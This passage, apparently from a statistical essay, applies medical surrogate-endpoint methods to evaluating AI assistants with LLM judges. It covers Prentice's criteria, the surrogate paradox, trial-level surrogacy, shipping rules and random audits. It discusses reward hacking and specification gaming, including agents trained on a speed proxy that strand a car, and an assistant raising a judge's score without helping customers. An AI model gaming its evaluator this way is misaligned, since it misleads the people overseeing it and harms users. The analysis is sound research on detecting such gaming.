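These criteria are still hard to meet. Tumour shrinkage satisfies the first criterion only if the treatments don't affect mortality by routes that bypass the tumour, such as toxic side effects. In trials of breast cancer screening, Prentice considered a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a surrogate for death. The definition of "advanced" then has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, and narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they were screened.

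Validity also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a judge that works for comparing two prompts may fail for a version of the assistant trained against it.

### The proportion of effect explained

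A small trial will often fail to reject Prentice's first criterion even when it is false. In 1992, Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for. An analyst regresses the outcome on treatment alone, which gives a coefficient β_T, and then on treatment and surrogate together, which gives an adjusted coefficient β_S. The proportion explained is

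PE = 1 − β_S/β_T.

In linear regression, β_T = ab + β_S, where a is the effect of treatment on the surrogate and b is the slope of the outcome on the surrogate within treatment groups. So PE = ab/(ab + β_S), which lies between 0 and 1 only if ab and β_S don't have opposite signs. Suppose a drug adds three months of life through the surrogate and takes away two through a side effect. The total effect is one month, and PE is 3. If the side effect takes away four months instead, the total effect is −1 month and PE is −3.

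The ratio is also unstable when the total effect is small. If ab is 0.8 months and the total effect is one month with a standard error of 0.5, the 95% interval for the total effect runs from 0.02 to 1.98, so PE could be anything from 0.4 to 40. Even a PE of exactly 1 gives limited reassurance. The judge in the two-reply example has a PE of 1 because the adjusted effect is zero, yet its score rises as the number of solved problems falls.

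### Frangakis and Rubin's objection

Prentice's first criterion and Freedman's ratio both compare treated and untreated patients who have the same value of S. But treatment may have changed S, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose half the patients are robust and have a stable rhythm with or without a drug, while the other half are frail and have a stable rhythm only on a drug. The table gives survival rates for two imaginary drugs.

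| | Robust patients | Frail patients | Everyone with a stable rhythm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drug | 90% | 50% | 90% (robust only) |
| Drug A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Drug B | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Drug A has no effect on anyone's survival, but it appears to reduce survival by 20 percentage points among patients with a stable rhythm, because the treated patients in that group include frail ones. Drug B passes Prentice's test, since 90% of patients with a stable rhythm survive with or without the drug. But it raises robust patients' survival by 10 points without changing their rhythm, so part of its benefit does not come through the surrogate. The test does not detect this because frail patients lower the average survival of treated patients with a stable rhythm.

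In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin argued that surrogates should be evaluated using causal effects, which compare the same people under both treatments. *Informed decision‐making* explains one of their requirements, causal necessity, which means that treatment can affect the true outcome only if it has affected the surrogate. Drug B violates this requirement. Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping patients by the pair (S₀, S₁), the surrogate values that a patient would have without and with treatment. These groups are called principal strata, and treatment can't move anyone between them. *Hard, harder, hardest* formalizes the idea that, for a good surrogate, treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in strata where S₀ = S₁ and some effect in strata where they differ.

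In a medical trial, nobody observes both S₀ and S₁ for the same patient, so the strata can't be observed directly. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites counterexamples by Pearl and Bareinboim in which a surrogate meets the principal-stratification criterion but is useless for prediction, and others in which it predicts well but fails the criterion.

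AI developers have an advantage here because they can score both versions' replies to the same ticket. The company can have both versions of its assistant answer a ticket, score both replies, and send one at random. The two scores give the ticket's stratum for those replies. If the new version solves more or fewer problems than the old one among tickets whose two replies scored the same, the judge's score leaves out something that affects the outcome.

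### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, which Chen, Geng and Jia defined in 2007, treatment improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average, but treatment makes the outcome worse on average. To see how this can happen, suppose treatment changes person i's surrogate by aᵢ, each unit of the surrogate changes the outcome by bᵢ, and treatment also has a direct effect dᵢ that bypasses the surrogate. The total effect on that person is aᵢbᵢ + dᵢ, and averaging gives

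average effect on Y = E[a] E[b] + Cov(a, b) + E[d].

People who rely on a surrogate usually consider only the first term, and they often replace E[b] with a slope from observational data. They can go wrong if the treatment does direct harm, if confounding distorts the slope, or if a and b are negatively correlated across people.

Warfarin prevents strokes but can also harm patients directly by causing fatal bleeding. The size of such a harm matters, but so does its relation to the surrogate. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival if the risk of a lethal side effect is unrelated to the surrogate, but they may not predict it at all if that risk grows in proportion to the benefit.

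Confounding can mislead even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose a patient's underlying health U affects both the surrogate and the outcome, with S = U + T and Y = 3U − S, where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones. Then Y = 2S among untreated patients and Y = 2S − 3 among treated patients, so S and Y are perfectly correlated within each group. But the treatment raises each patient's S by 1, which lowers Y by 1. Freedman's proportion is 1 − (−3)/(−1) = −2, although the whole effect passes through the surrogate. Ticket difficulty could confound a judge's score in a similar way. If easy tickets get confident replies and usually end well, confidence will predict success across tickets, but making the reply to a hard ticket sound more confident won't fix the fault.

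The remaining route needs neither a direct effect nor a distorted slope. In 40% of patients, treatment raises S by 2 and each unit of S lowers Y by 1. In the other 60%, treatment leaves S alone and each unit of S would raise Y by 3. Then

E[a] = 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8

E[b] = 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 3 = 1.4

E[ab] = 0.4 × 2 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 × 3 = −0.8.

A trial of the treatment would correctly show that it raises S by 0.8 on average. A second trial, which changed S directly, would correctly show that each unit of S raises Y by 1.4 on average. Multiplying these two effects gives a predicted gain in Y of 1.12, but the treatment lowers Y by 0.8 because it raises S only in the people whom a higher S harms.

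Chen, Geng and Jia illustrated the paradox with invented figures for an antiarrhythmic drug, which Yin and colleagues reproduce. For 30% of patients, a corrected rhythm raises the chance of a good outcome from 0 to 98%, but the drug lowers their chance of a corrected rhythm from 98% to 79%. For the other 70%, the drug raises the chance of a corrected rhythm from 2% to 99%, but the chance of a good outcome is 98% or 99% whether or not their rhythm is corrected. On average, the drug raises the rate of corrected rhythms by 62 percentage points and a corrected rhythm raises the rate of good outcomes by 30 points, yet the drug lowers the rate of good outcomes by 5 points.

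A correct average can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case that satisfies Prentice's first criterion. In it, treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. Treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but 23.5% of people do worse because of it.

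### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia gave sufficient conditions on the joint distribution of the surrogate, the outcome and any unmeasured factors. One simple condition applies when treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. At every level of the unmeasured factor, treatment must not make good surrogate values less likely, and better surrogate values must not lower the average outcome. The arrhythmia example fails this condition because the drug makes a corrected rhythm less likely for 30% of patients. Yin and colleagues object that nobody can test a condition on unmeasured factors.

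VanderWeele's conditions, published in 2013, also cover treatments with a direct effect on the true endpoint. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele suggested asking about a proposed surrogate: whether treatment might harm the true endpoint directly, whether confounding might explain the association between surrogate and endpoint, and whether treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the endpoint. Answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence in the surrogate, but the answers are subjective judgements.

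In 2011, Wu and colleagues proposed conditions on observable data, which Ma and colleagues restate. In at least one trial group, the average outcome must rise with the surrogate, and at every surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. If these conditions hold and treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, treatment can't lower the average outcome. But checking the conditions requires outcomes for treated patients, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

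Yin and colleagues need outcomes only from untreated patients in an earlier study. They consider a yes/no surrogate that carries the whole effect, and write γ for the average effect on the outcome of setting S to 1 instead of 0. Anyone who would do well with S = 1 also does well under treatment, unless treatment leaves them with S = 0. Therefore

P(Y = 1 | T = 1) ≥ P(Y = 1 if S is set to 1) − P(S = 0 | T = 1).

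The first term on the right equals γ + P(Y = 1 if S is set to 0), which is at least γ + P(Y = 1, S = 0 | T = 0). Subtracting P(Y = 1 | T = 0) from both sides gives

effect on Y ≥ γ − P(S = 0 | T = 1) − P(Y = 1, S = 1 | T = 0).

If γ is larger than the sum of the last two terms, treatment must improve the outcome. A similar argument gives a second threshold, and exceeding either is enough. In the arrhythmia example, γ is 0.301, which is below the lower threshold of 0.372. Yin and colleagues also prove that no better criterion is possible with these data, because if γ exceeds neither threshold, some process in which the paradox occurs would produce the same data.

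One trial gave 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes either a strict or a standard target for blood pressure. Applying the criterion to this trial, on the rough assumption that normal blood pressure raises ten-year survival by 1.35 percentage points, shows that the strict target's effect on survival could lie anywhere between −33 and +17 points. Ruling out harm would have required γ to exceed 0.69. The wide range shows how little one can conclude about survival from surrogate data without further assumptions, even for blood pressure. It is not evidence that strict targets increase deaths.

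### A judge's score does not cause the outcome

Blood pressure lies on the causal path to strokes and heart attacks, so lowering it can prevent them. A judge's score only measures the assistant's reply, so if an engineer changed the logged score from 0 to 1 after the assistant had answered, the customer's problem would be unchanged.

In the notation above, b is zero for every ticket and γ is zero, so a judge can never meet Yin and colleagues' thresholds. None of the new version's effect on the customer passes through the score. Any correlation between score and outcome is confounding in the medical sense, because both depend on the reply and the ticket.

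Prentice's first criterion can still hold, because it concerns information and does not require a causal path. For a judge, it means that replies with the same score must solve the same share of problems, whichever version of the assistant wrote them. However, an assistant can raise the score through anything the judge reads, including features that don't help the customer. A drug could similarly change a blood pressure reading by interfering with the cuff, but few drugs act that way, whereas training against a judge favours any change that raises its score.

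Some measurements of an AI system lie on the causal path. For example, the company could record whether the customer carried out the repair steps. An assistant can't raise that measure just by sounding reassuring, but it could still persuade customers to carry out useless steps.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy ranks policies in the right order. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that one function gives A a higher average reward than B and the other gives B a higher average reward than A. Otherwise the functions are unhackable, even if one gives two policies the same average reward and the other does not.

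Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten (1 versus 0.9), but it is worth less to the owner (1 versus 1.9).

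Their main theorem shows that this holds generally. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which is a set that includes, around each of its policies, every policy whose action probabilities differ by small enough amounts. Then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the larger set rank all its policies identically. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in that set the same value.

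The proof uses the same geometry that Karwowski and colleagues use, in which every reward is a direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and a small enough change stays inside an open set of policies. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, because they also include an open set.

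The theorem rules out even some proxies that rank every individual reply correctly. Suppose three replies solve 25%, 50% and 75% of problems and score 0, 2 and 3. Always sending the middle reply scores 2 and solves 50%, while sending the best reply 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time scores 1.8 on average but solves 55%.

For replies to a single prompt, Prentice's first criterion holds for every pair of policies if replies with equal scores have equal solve rates, so that the solve rate is some function h of the score. The theorem requires h to be a rising straight line for a non-trivial proxy and goal to be unhackable over all policies. The three scores above therefore satisfy Prentice's criterion but are hackable. A company could learn h from outcomes and compare versions using the calibrated scores, roughly as a method called Causal Judge Evaluation does, but training on the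 raw scores could still mislead the company.

When the company compares only two versions, neither condition implies the other. The judge in the two-reply example satisfies Prentice's criterion but ranks the versions in the wrong order. If a new version scored higher and also solved more problems than the old one at every score, the judge would rank the two correctly but violate the criterion.

Skalse and colleagues also show that for a finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof had assumed without stating, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often a policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line. An assistant with two possible replies breaks this condition, since a single probability describes each policy.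 Any score that isn't constant then ranks the policies either all correctly or all in reverse. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, and finds that the guarantee for finite sets does not hold for these agents.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts policies that training would probably never reach, such as one where a dishwashing robot happens to solve climate change. A hackable proxy also need not cause harm in practice. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, practically all the proxies were hackable by this definition, but the true reward rose and then fell in fewer than a fifth of cases.

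### Gaming despite a positive correlation

An early experiment tested whether a positive correlation prevents specification gaming. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks on nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic control, Covid policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capabilities, mainly by changing network size. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

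In one traffic task, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because passengers on the ramp were stuck.

The researchers then measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of the same policy, both early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. Gaming occurred in some cases where both correlations were positive, but not where they were very high. With only 30 runs, these estimates are rough. A measured correlation of 0.5, for example, has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Whether the insulin case counts as gaming also depends on what one takes as the goal. Larger networks reduced the patient's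 medical risk, but the "true" reward fell because the researchers had defined it as low cost.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested four tasks in this way, and the correlation was negative only in the traffic task with the stranded car. But when a standard model of human driving controlled the cars, higher speed went with shorter commutes. The same two measures can therefore be positively correlated under one policy and negatively correlated under another. Correlation across runs of one policy is like correlation across patients in one arm of a trial. It doesn't show what happens to both measures when the policy changes. Researchers can study that by comparing effects across many trials (trial-level surrogacy).

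Laidlaw and colleagues build this into their definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. By that definition, the judge in the two-reply example was not a proxy, because its correlation with the solve rate was −1 from the start.

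### Language models in place of human subjects

Some organisations now want to run experiments on language models instead of people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) uses Prentice's criterion to work out when this gives the right answer for humans. W is the treatment, X the background information, Y the human outcome and Y\* the model's simulated outcome. The first assumption is that Y is independent of W given X and Y\*. In a test that compares a headline written as a question with one written as a statement, this means that if X is the same and the model predicts the same click rate for both, people must also click on both equally often.

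The paper's causal diagram shows Y\* as a step between the treatment and the human outcome. But readers never see the model's prediction, so it can't cause them to click. As with a judge, the assumption can hold only if the prediction contains all the relevant information about the treatment.

Under this assumption, a company can use human data to learn a calibration function μ, the average human outcome for each combination of X and Y\*. It then applies μ to simulated data. This step also assumes comparability, meaning that the relation between Y\* and Y is the same in both datasets. The model's predictions can then be on the wrong scale, as long as μ corrects them.

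Persson and colleagues tested the method on 417 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, each of which compared a question with another kind of headline. Questions reduced human clicks by 11.6 per 10,000 views. Averaging ten predictions per headline from GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024, gave a predicted reduction of 4.5, or 39% of the human effect. Linear calibration raised this to 5.6. Two methods more flexible than linear calibration gave 7.9 and 7.2, or 68% and 62% of the human effect. The researchers describe these results as closing the gap, but the estimates are still below the human effect, although the remaining differences are within sampling error.

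Averaging several predictions helps because random variation in the model's answers weakens the estimated effect. Under a linear model, the method recovers a fraction

Var(θ | X) / [Var(θ | X) + σ²/K]

of the true effect, where θ is the model's average prediction, σ² is the variance of a single answer and K is the number of answers averaged. This has the same form as the shrinkage factor for noisy scores. In a simulation with very noisy answers and a true effect of 0.30, one answer per person gave an estimate of 0.02, and 200 answers gave 0.28.

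Averaging can't fix predictions that are wrong on average because surrogacy fails. Where human outcomes exist for past treatments, researchers can check whether the calibrated predictions have the right mean in each group. This check can refute the surrogacy assumption but not confirm it. In one simulation, researchers calibrated μ on two treatments and applied it to a third, which had an effect that the surrogate missed. The estimate for the third treatment was 0.14 below its true effect of 0.72.

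For treatments that people have already tried, the surrogacy assumption can hold without telling us much. Suppose X identifies the article, and the model always predicts 80 clicks per 10,000 views for the article's question headline and 90 for its statement headline. The article and the prediction together then determine which headline readers saw, so the assumption holds automatically. But μ only describes how people responded to those two headlines. The model saves work only if the same μ holds for headlines that nobody has tested on people, and checking that requires human data.

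## Whether an effect on the proxy predicts an effect on the goal

A trial that measures both a surrogate and the true endpoint gives one estimate of the treatment's effect on each. That is weak evidence about the next treatment, which might improve the surrogate by the same amount without helping patients. To predict the effect on the true endpoint from the effect on the surrogate, researchers need many trials that measured both, and the two effects must be correlated across those trials. Statisticians call this property trial-level surrogacy.

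### Comparing effects across trials

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, proposed a regression in which each trial is one data point. Let τ_S be a treatment's true effect on the surrogate and τ_Y its true effect on the endpoint that matters. Across trials,

τ_Y = c + kτ_S + u,

where u has variance v. Trials only estimate the two effects, so the model also allows for sampling error in both. If v is zero, the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the true endpoint. If c is not zero, treatments that leave the surrogate alone still help or harm patients on average, so part of their effect takes another route.

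Daniels and Hughes applied the model to 24 treatment comparisons from 15 trials of HIV drugs. The surrogate was the six-month change in the blood count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes. The true endpoint was AIDS or death within two years. An advantage of 10 cells per cubic millimetre was associated with about an 8% lower hazard of AIDS or death, and the data were consistent with c = 0. They also predicted each comparison from the other 23, and all 24 of their 95% intervals contained the observed result.

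The intervals were wide, however. Even if the CD4 effect were measured exactly, a drug would need an advantage of 20 to 30 cells for the interval to exclude zero benefit. With the precision of a typical trial, it would need 30 to 40 cells, and only eight of the 24 comparisons reached 30.

Analyses within single trials, by contrast, had suggested that CD4 counts explained at most about 30% of the benefit of zidovudine, an early HIV drug. Both findings can be right, because if CD4 counts accounted for 30% of every drug's benefit, a drug's effect on them would still predict its total benefit perfectly.

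Buyse and colleagues (2000) put patients and trials into one model with two levels. For each patient in a trial,

S = m_S + τ_S T + e_S

Y = m_Y + τ_Y T + e_Y,

where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. The m and τ terms are the same for everyone in a trial but differ between trials, while the e terms differ between patients. The squared correlation between e_S and e_Y is the individual-level association. The squared correlation between τ_S and τ_Y is the trial-level R². (The full version also uses m_S to predict τ_Y.) As Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, explain, knowing τ_S reduces the variance of τ_Y to (1 − R²) times its original value. An R² of 0.57 therefore leaves a typical prediction error 66% as large as with no surrogate at all.

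The table gives results from Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*.

| Disease | Surrogate | True endpoint | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time to progression or death | Survival | 0.89 | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Time to progression or death | Survival | 0.57 | 0.57 (0.41–0.72) |
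| Macular degeneration | Vision at 6 months | Vision at 1 year | 0.48 | 0.69 (0.52–0.86) |
| Schizophrenia | Symptom scale | Doctor's overall rating | 0.51 | 0.56 (0.43–0.68) |

The same surrogate does well in ovarian cancer and poorly in another cancer. Even in ovarian cancer it has limited use, because the disease can take years to progress and patients usually die within months of progression, so waiting for progression instead of death saves little time. The ovarian figures also come from four trials of the same two drug combinations, which the researchers split into 50 units, mostly hospitals, so a high R² across those units is not evidence about a new drug.

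The trial-level R² also depends on the scale used for the endpoints. In *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (2004), Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues reanalysed the macular degeneration trial with yes/no versions of both endpoints and found a trial-level R² of 0.38. They stress that a surrogate's quality at the individual level implies nothing about its quality at the trial level.

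### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² does not tell a regulator whether a particular drug works. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical number, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the true endpoint. Suppose k is positive and the regression is known exactly. The lower end of the 95% prediction interval is then c + kτ_S − 1.96√v, and it reaches zero at

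τ_S = (1.96√v − c) / k.

The figure of 20 to 30 cells for HIV drugs is a threshold of this kind. In practice, researchers have to estimate the regression, which widens the interval and raises the threshold. With only a few trials, the threshold can be too high to reach even if R² is close to 1.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of treatments, turned these measures into a procedure. In *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), IQWiG counts a surrogate as valid if a highly reliable study finds a correlation between the effects with a lower confidence limit of at least 0.85. It takes a correlation of 0.7 or less as proof that the surrogate is invalid. These cut-offs apply to R and correspond to R² values of about 0.72 and 0.49. Between them, validity is unclear, and IQWiG decides using the threshold effect. If the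 whole 95% interval for a drug's effect on the surrogate lies above the threshold, IQWiG accepts this as proof of an effect on the true endpoint. If only the 80% interval lies above it, IQWiG accepts an "indication" of an effect.

Few surrogates meet the standard for validation. IQWiG reviewed 21 publications on validating surrogates in colon and breast cancer, and none consistently met recognised quality criteria. Two of them found a high correlation between effects on disease-free survival and on overall survival in early-stage colon cancer, but IQWiG rated their reliability as low and did not accept them as proof. The colorectal result in the table has an R² of 0.57, or a correlation of about 0.75, which would fall in the unclear range. Wallach and colleagues (2024) looked for meta-analyses of 37 surrogate markers on a list published by the US drug regulator and found none for 22 of them.

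The German standard may be too strict for the data that companies usually have. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated five trials of 1,000 patients each, with a drug that cut the hazard by 30% on both endpoints and a correlation of 0.85 between effects. The threshold method validated the surrogate in only about 40% of simulations, and the correlation method did worse. Both researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which has an interest in looser rules. Their comparison also disadvantages the correlation method, since a surrogate whose true correlation is exactly 0.85 should almost never have a lower confidence limit above 0.85. But the correlation method does need many trials. By a standard approximation, getting the lower limit above 0.85 takes about 15 trials if the observed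 correlation is 0.95 and about 86 if it is 0.9, even when every trial measures its effects without error.

### Why validity may not transfer to a new class of drugs

IQWiG warns that a surrogate may be valid for one intervention and not for another. Suppose each unit of improvement in a surrogate adds three months of life, and the side effects of one class of drugs take away one month per unit. Every trial in that class shows a gain of two months per unit, with a trial-level R² of 1 and c = 0. In a second class, side effects take away four months per unit. If a drug from the second class improves the surrogate by two units, the regression predicts a gain of four months, but the drug shortens life by two months, and more trials in the first class would not reveal this error.

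Daniels and Hughes said that their model could support preliminary approval, particularly if a new drug resembled the ones they had analysed. Thirteen of their 15 trials tested a single class of drug. One of the other two added nevirapine, a newer type, to a standard combination. CD4 counts rose by 26 cells more than on the combination alone, so the model predicted a hazard about 21% lower, but the observed hazard was 23% higher. This was the largest of the 24 prediction errors relative to its standard error. It was still within the range of chance, so it only illustrates the risk of applying the model to a different type of drug.

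### Treating each product change as a trial

Schultzberg applies this framework to AI products. Each change to a system, such as a new prompt or a different model, takes the place of a trial. The company measures the change's effect on the judge's score offline and its effect on users in an A/B test, a randomised trial on live traffic. After enough launches, the company can check whether gains in the judge's score have predicted gains for users.

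A short proof shows that Prentice's criteria are neither sufficient nor necessary for an effect on the proxy to predict an effect on the goal. The first half shows that they are not sufficient. Each change produces a score S = δT + noise and an outcome Y = (h/δ)S + noise. Across changes, δ is 1 or 2 and h is −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Once S is known, T gives no further information about Y, so Prentice's conditional independence criterion holds within every change. The effect on the score is δ, and the effect on the outcome is (h/δ) × δ = h. Because h is independent of δ, a change is as likely to hurt users as to help them, however much it raises the score.

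In the second half, S = δT + noise and Y = δT + separate noise. The treatment's effects on S and Y both equal δ, so the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome across changes. But because S is a noisy measure of what the treatment did, treated users still have better outcomes on average than untreated users with the same S, so the independence criterion fails.

The first case is rather contrived, because the relation between score and outcome has to reverse from one change to the next. The second is more ordinary, since noise in individual scores averages out over a trial. Molenberghs and colleagues suggested that measurement error might explain why vision at six months was a better proxy at the trial level than at the individual level.

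### Noise in the launch log

Past launches give only estimates of both effects, and noise hides the relation between them. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they leave the covariance alone but inflate both variances, so the squared correlation shrinks. In Schultzberg's running example, the true effects on a support agent's judged success rate have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points) and the estimates add an error variance of 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. For the true resolution rate, both variances are 0.09, so half is real. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as

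0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The remedy is to subtract the known error variances from the observed variances before computing R². In simulations with 200 launches, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measures, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by 0.03 on average, but individual corrected estimates were typically off by 0.17.

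The correction can also overstate R². If a company scores the same user sessions that its A/B test measures, the errors in the scores and the test results are correlated, and this shared noise looks like surrogacy. With an error correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated at 0.98. A launch log is also biased if the company only ran A/B tests on changes that had already passed an offline check. The scores then vary little, and subtracting the usual noise can remove nearly all of that variation. In Schultzberg's example, this raises the estimate of a true R² of 0.6 to 1.

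### A judge that treats old and new outputs differently

Sampling noise shrinks as the company scores more tasks, but a biased judge stays biased. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. The old version of the assistant gives good replies to 63% of tickets and the new version to 65%, a true gain of 2.0 points. The old version's pass rate is

0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%.

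If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the new one passes 60.25% of the time. The measured gain is 1.7 points, which is the true gain times 0.85. A constant factor like this does no harm if it stays the same across launches. But if the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because it dislikes their style, the new pass rate is

0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%.

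The measured effect is now −0.25 points. If the company knew that the judge's accuracy differed by at most three points between versions, but not in which direction, the true effect could lie anywhere between −3.8 and +3.2 points. To narrow this range, people need to label replies from both versions. A judge's preference for text from its own model is one documented cause of such differences in accuracy.

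### A rule for shipping, testing or stopping

Schultzberg derives a rule for deciding what to do with a new change when the launch log is reliable. He assumes that the true effects are jointly normal. Given an observed gain x on the judge, the effect on users is then normal with mean m(x) and variance v. The probability that the change does not help is Φ(−m(x)/√v), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The company ships the change without an A/B test if this probability is at most α, drops it if the probability of a benefit is at most α, and runs a test otherwise.

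In the running example, the average change gains 0.5 points on the judge and 0.05 points in resolved tickets. The judge's measured gain has a standard error of 1 point. This gives

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5), √v = 0.216.

With α = 10%, the company ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points on the judge and drops those that lose at least 3.02. A gain of 2.94 points predicts an increase of only 0.28 points in resolved tickets, but this prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so the risk that the true effect is negative is 10%. Under this rule, the company ships 14% of changes, drops 6%, and tests the other 80%. The shipping threshold would be 4.84 points with an R² of 0.3 and 1.85 points with an R² of 0.9.

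Only 4.9% of shipped changes fail to help, because most clear the threshold by some margin. But estimating the regression adds risk. With a target of 5%, the rule exceeded it in 13% of simulated logs of 200 launches.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the Upworthy archive, which Persson and colleagues also used. A language model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was clicks. The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain this low value, since 93% of the observed variance in rating effects and 74% of that in click effects was real. The fitted shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so every headline would need a test. This shows that the rule prevents shipping on a useless score, but it is weak evidence about judges in general, because withholding information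 may itself make a headline attract clicks.

Mixing different kinds of change can make a useless score look good. Suppose that within each of two classes, the effects on the score and the goal are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Both effects average −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Pooling equal numbers from each class gives a covariance of 9 and variances of 10, so R² = 81/100. The score only distinguishes the classes, which the company could do already. Schultzberg therefore insists on defining the classes before looking at the data. But a class can still contain unnoticed subgroups. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a weaker relation than the rest. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of shipped changes failed to help, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%.

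### Random audits

Once the company follows the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.0 and +2.9. It no longer measures outcomes for the changes it ships, which are the ones that can hurt users. Schultzberg proves that the results of the remaining tests are compatible with any failure rate among shipped changes, from 0 to 100%.

He simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, true gains on the judge beyond 2 points were associated with worse outcomes instead of better ones, as might happen if developers had begun to game the judge. The company kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs.

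The remedy is to randomly pick some of the changes that the rule would ship and test them anyway. Because the choice is random, the audited changes are representative of everything the company ships. When the company audited 40% of these changes, about eight per period, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods. Over the rest of the simulation, the number of harmful changes it shipped fell from 59 to 23. Audits don't have to delay a launch, since the company can ship a change and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

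### The surrogate index and Causal Judge Evaluation

A company without a long launch log can instead use a surrogate index, proposed by Athey and colleagues (2019). The index, f(S, X), predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term surrogates S and background information X. Researchers fit it on a dataset where the outcomes are known and apply it to one where they aren't, as Persson and colleagues did with their calibration function. If long support replies solve fewer problems than short ones that get the same score from the judge, an index that includes length will correct for this, whereas the raw score will favour a version that just writes more. Researchers usually have to assume that f is the same in both datasets.

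Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give a way to test that assumption. They first collect a small number of expensive labels on the base policy's outputs and fit an increasing curve that converts the judge's scores into expected labels, with an optional adjustment for length. For each new policy, they then label a small sample of its outputs and check whether the actual label minus the predicted one, Y − f(S, X), averages zero. This average is the error in the policy's estimated value. If the policy fails this check, the company either fits a new curve for it or makes no claim about its value.

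The experiment testing the method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and five policies: a base model, a clone of it, a premium model, a version with a different prompt, and an adversarial one that was deliberately unhelpful. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, a language model released in 2025, so the experiment shows how well a cheap judge can imitate a stronger one, but not how well either predicts what users experience.

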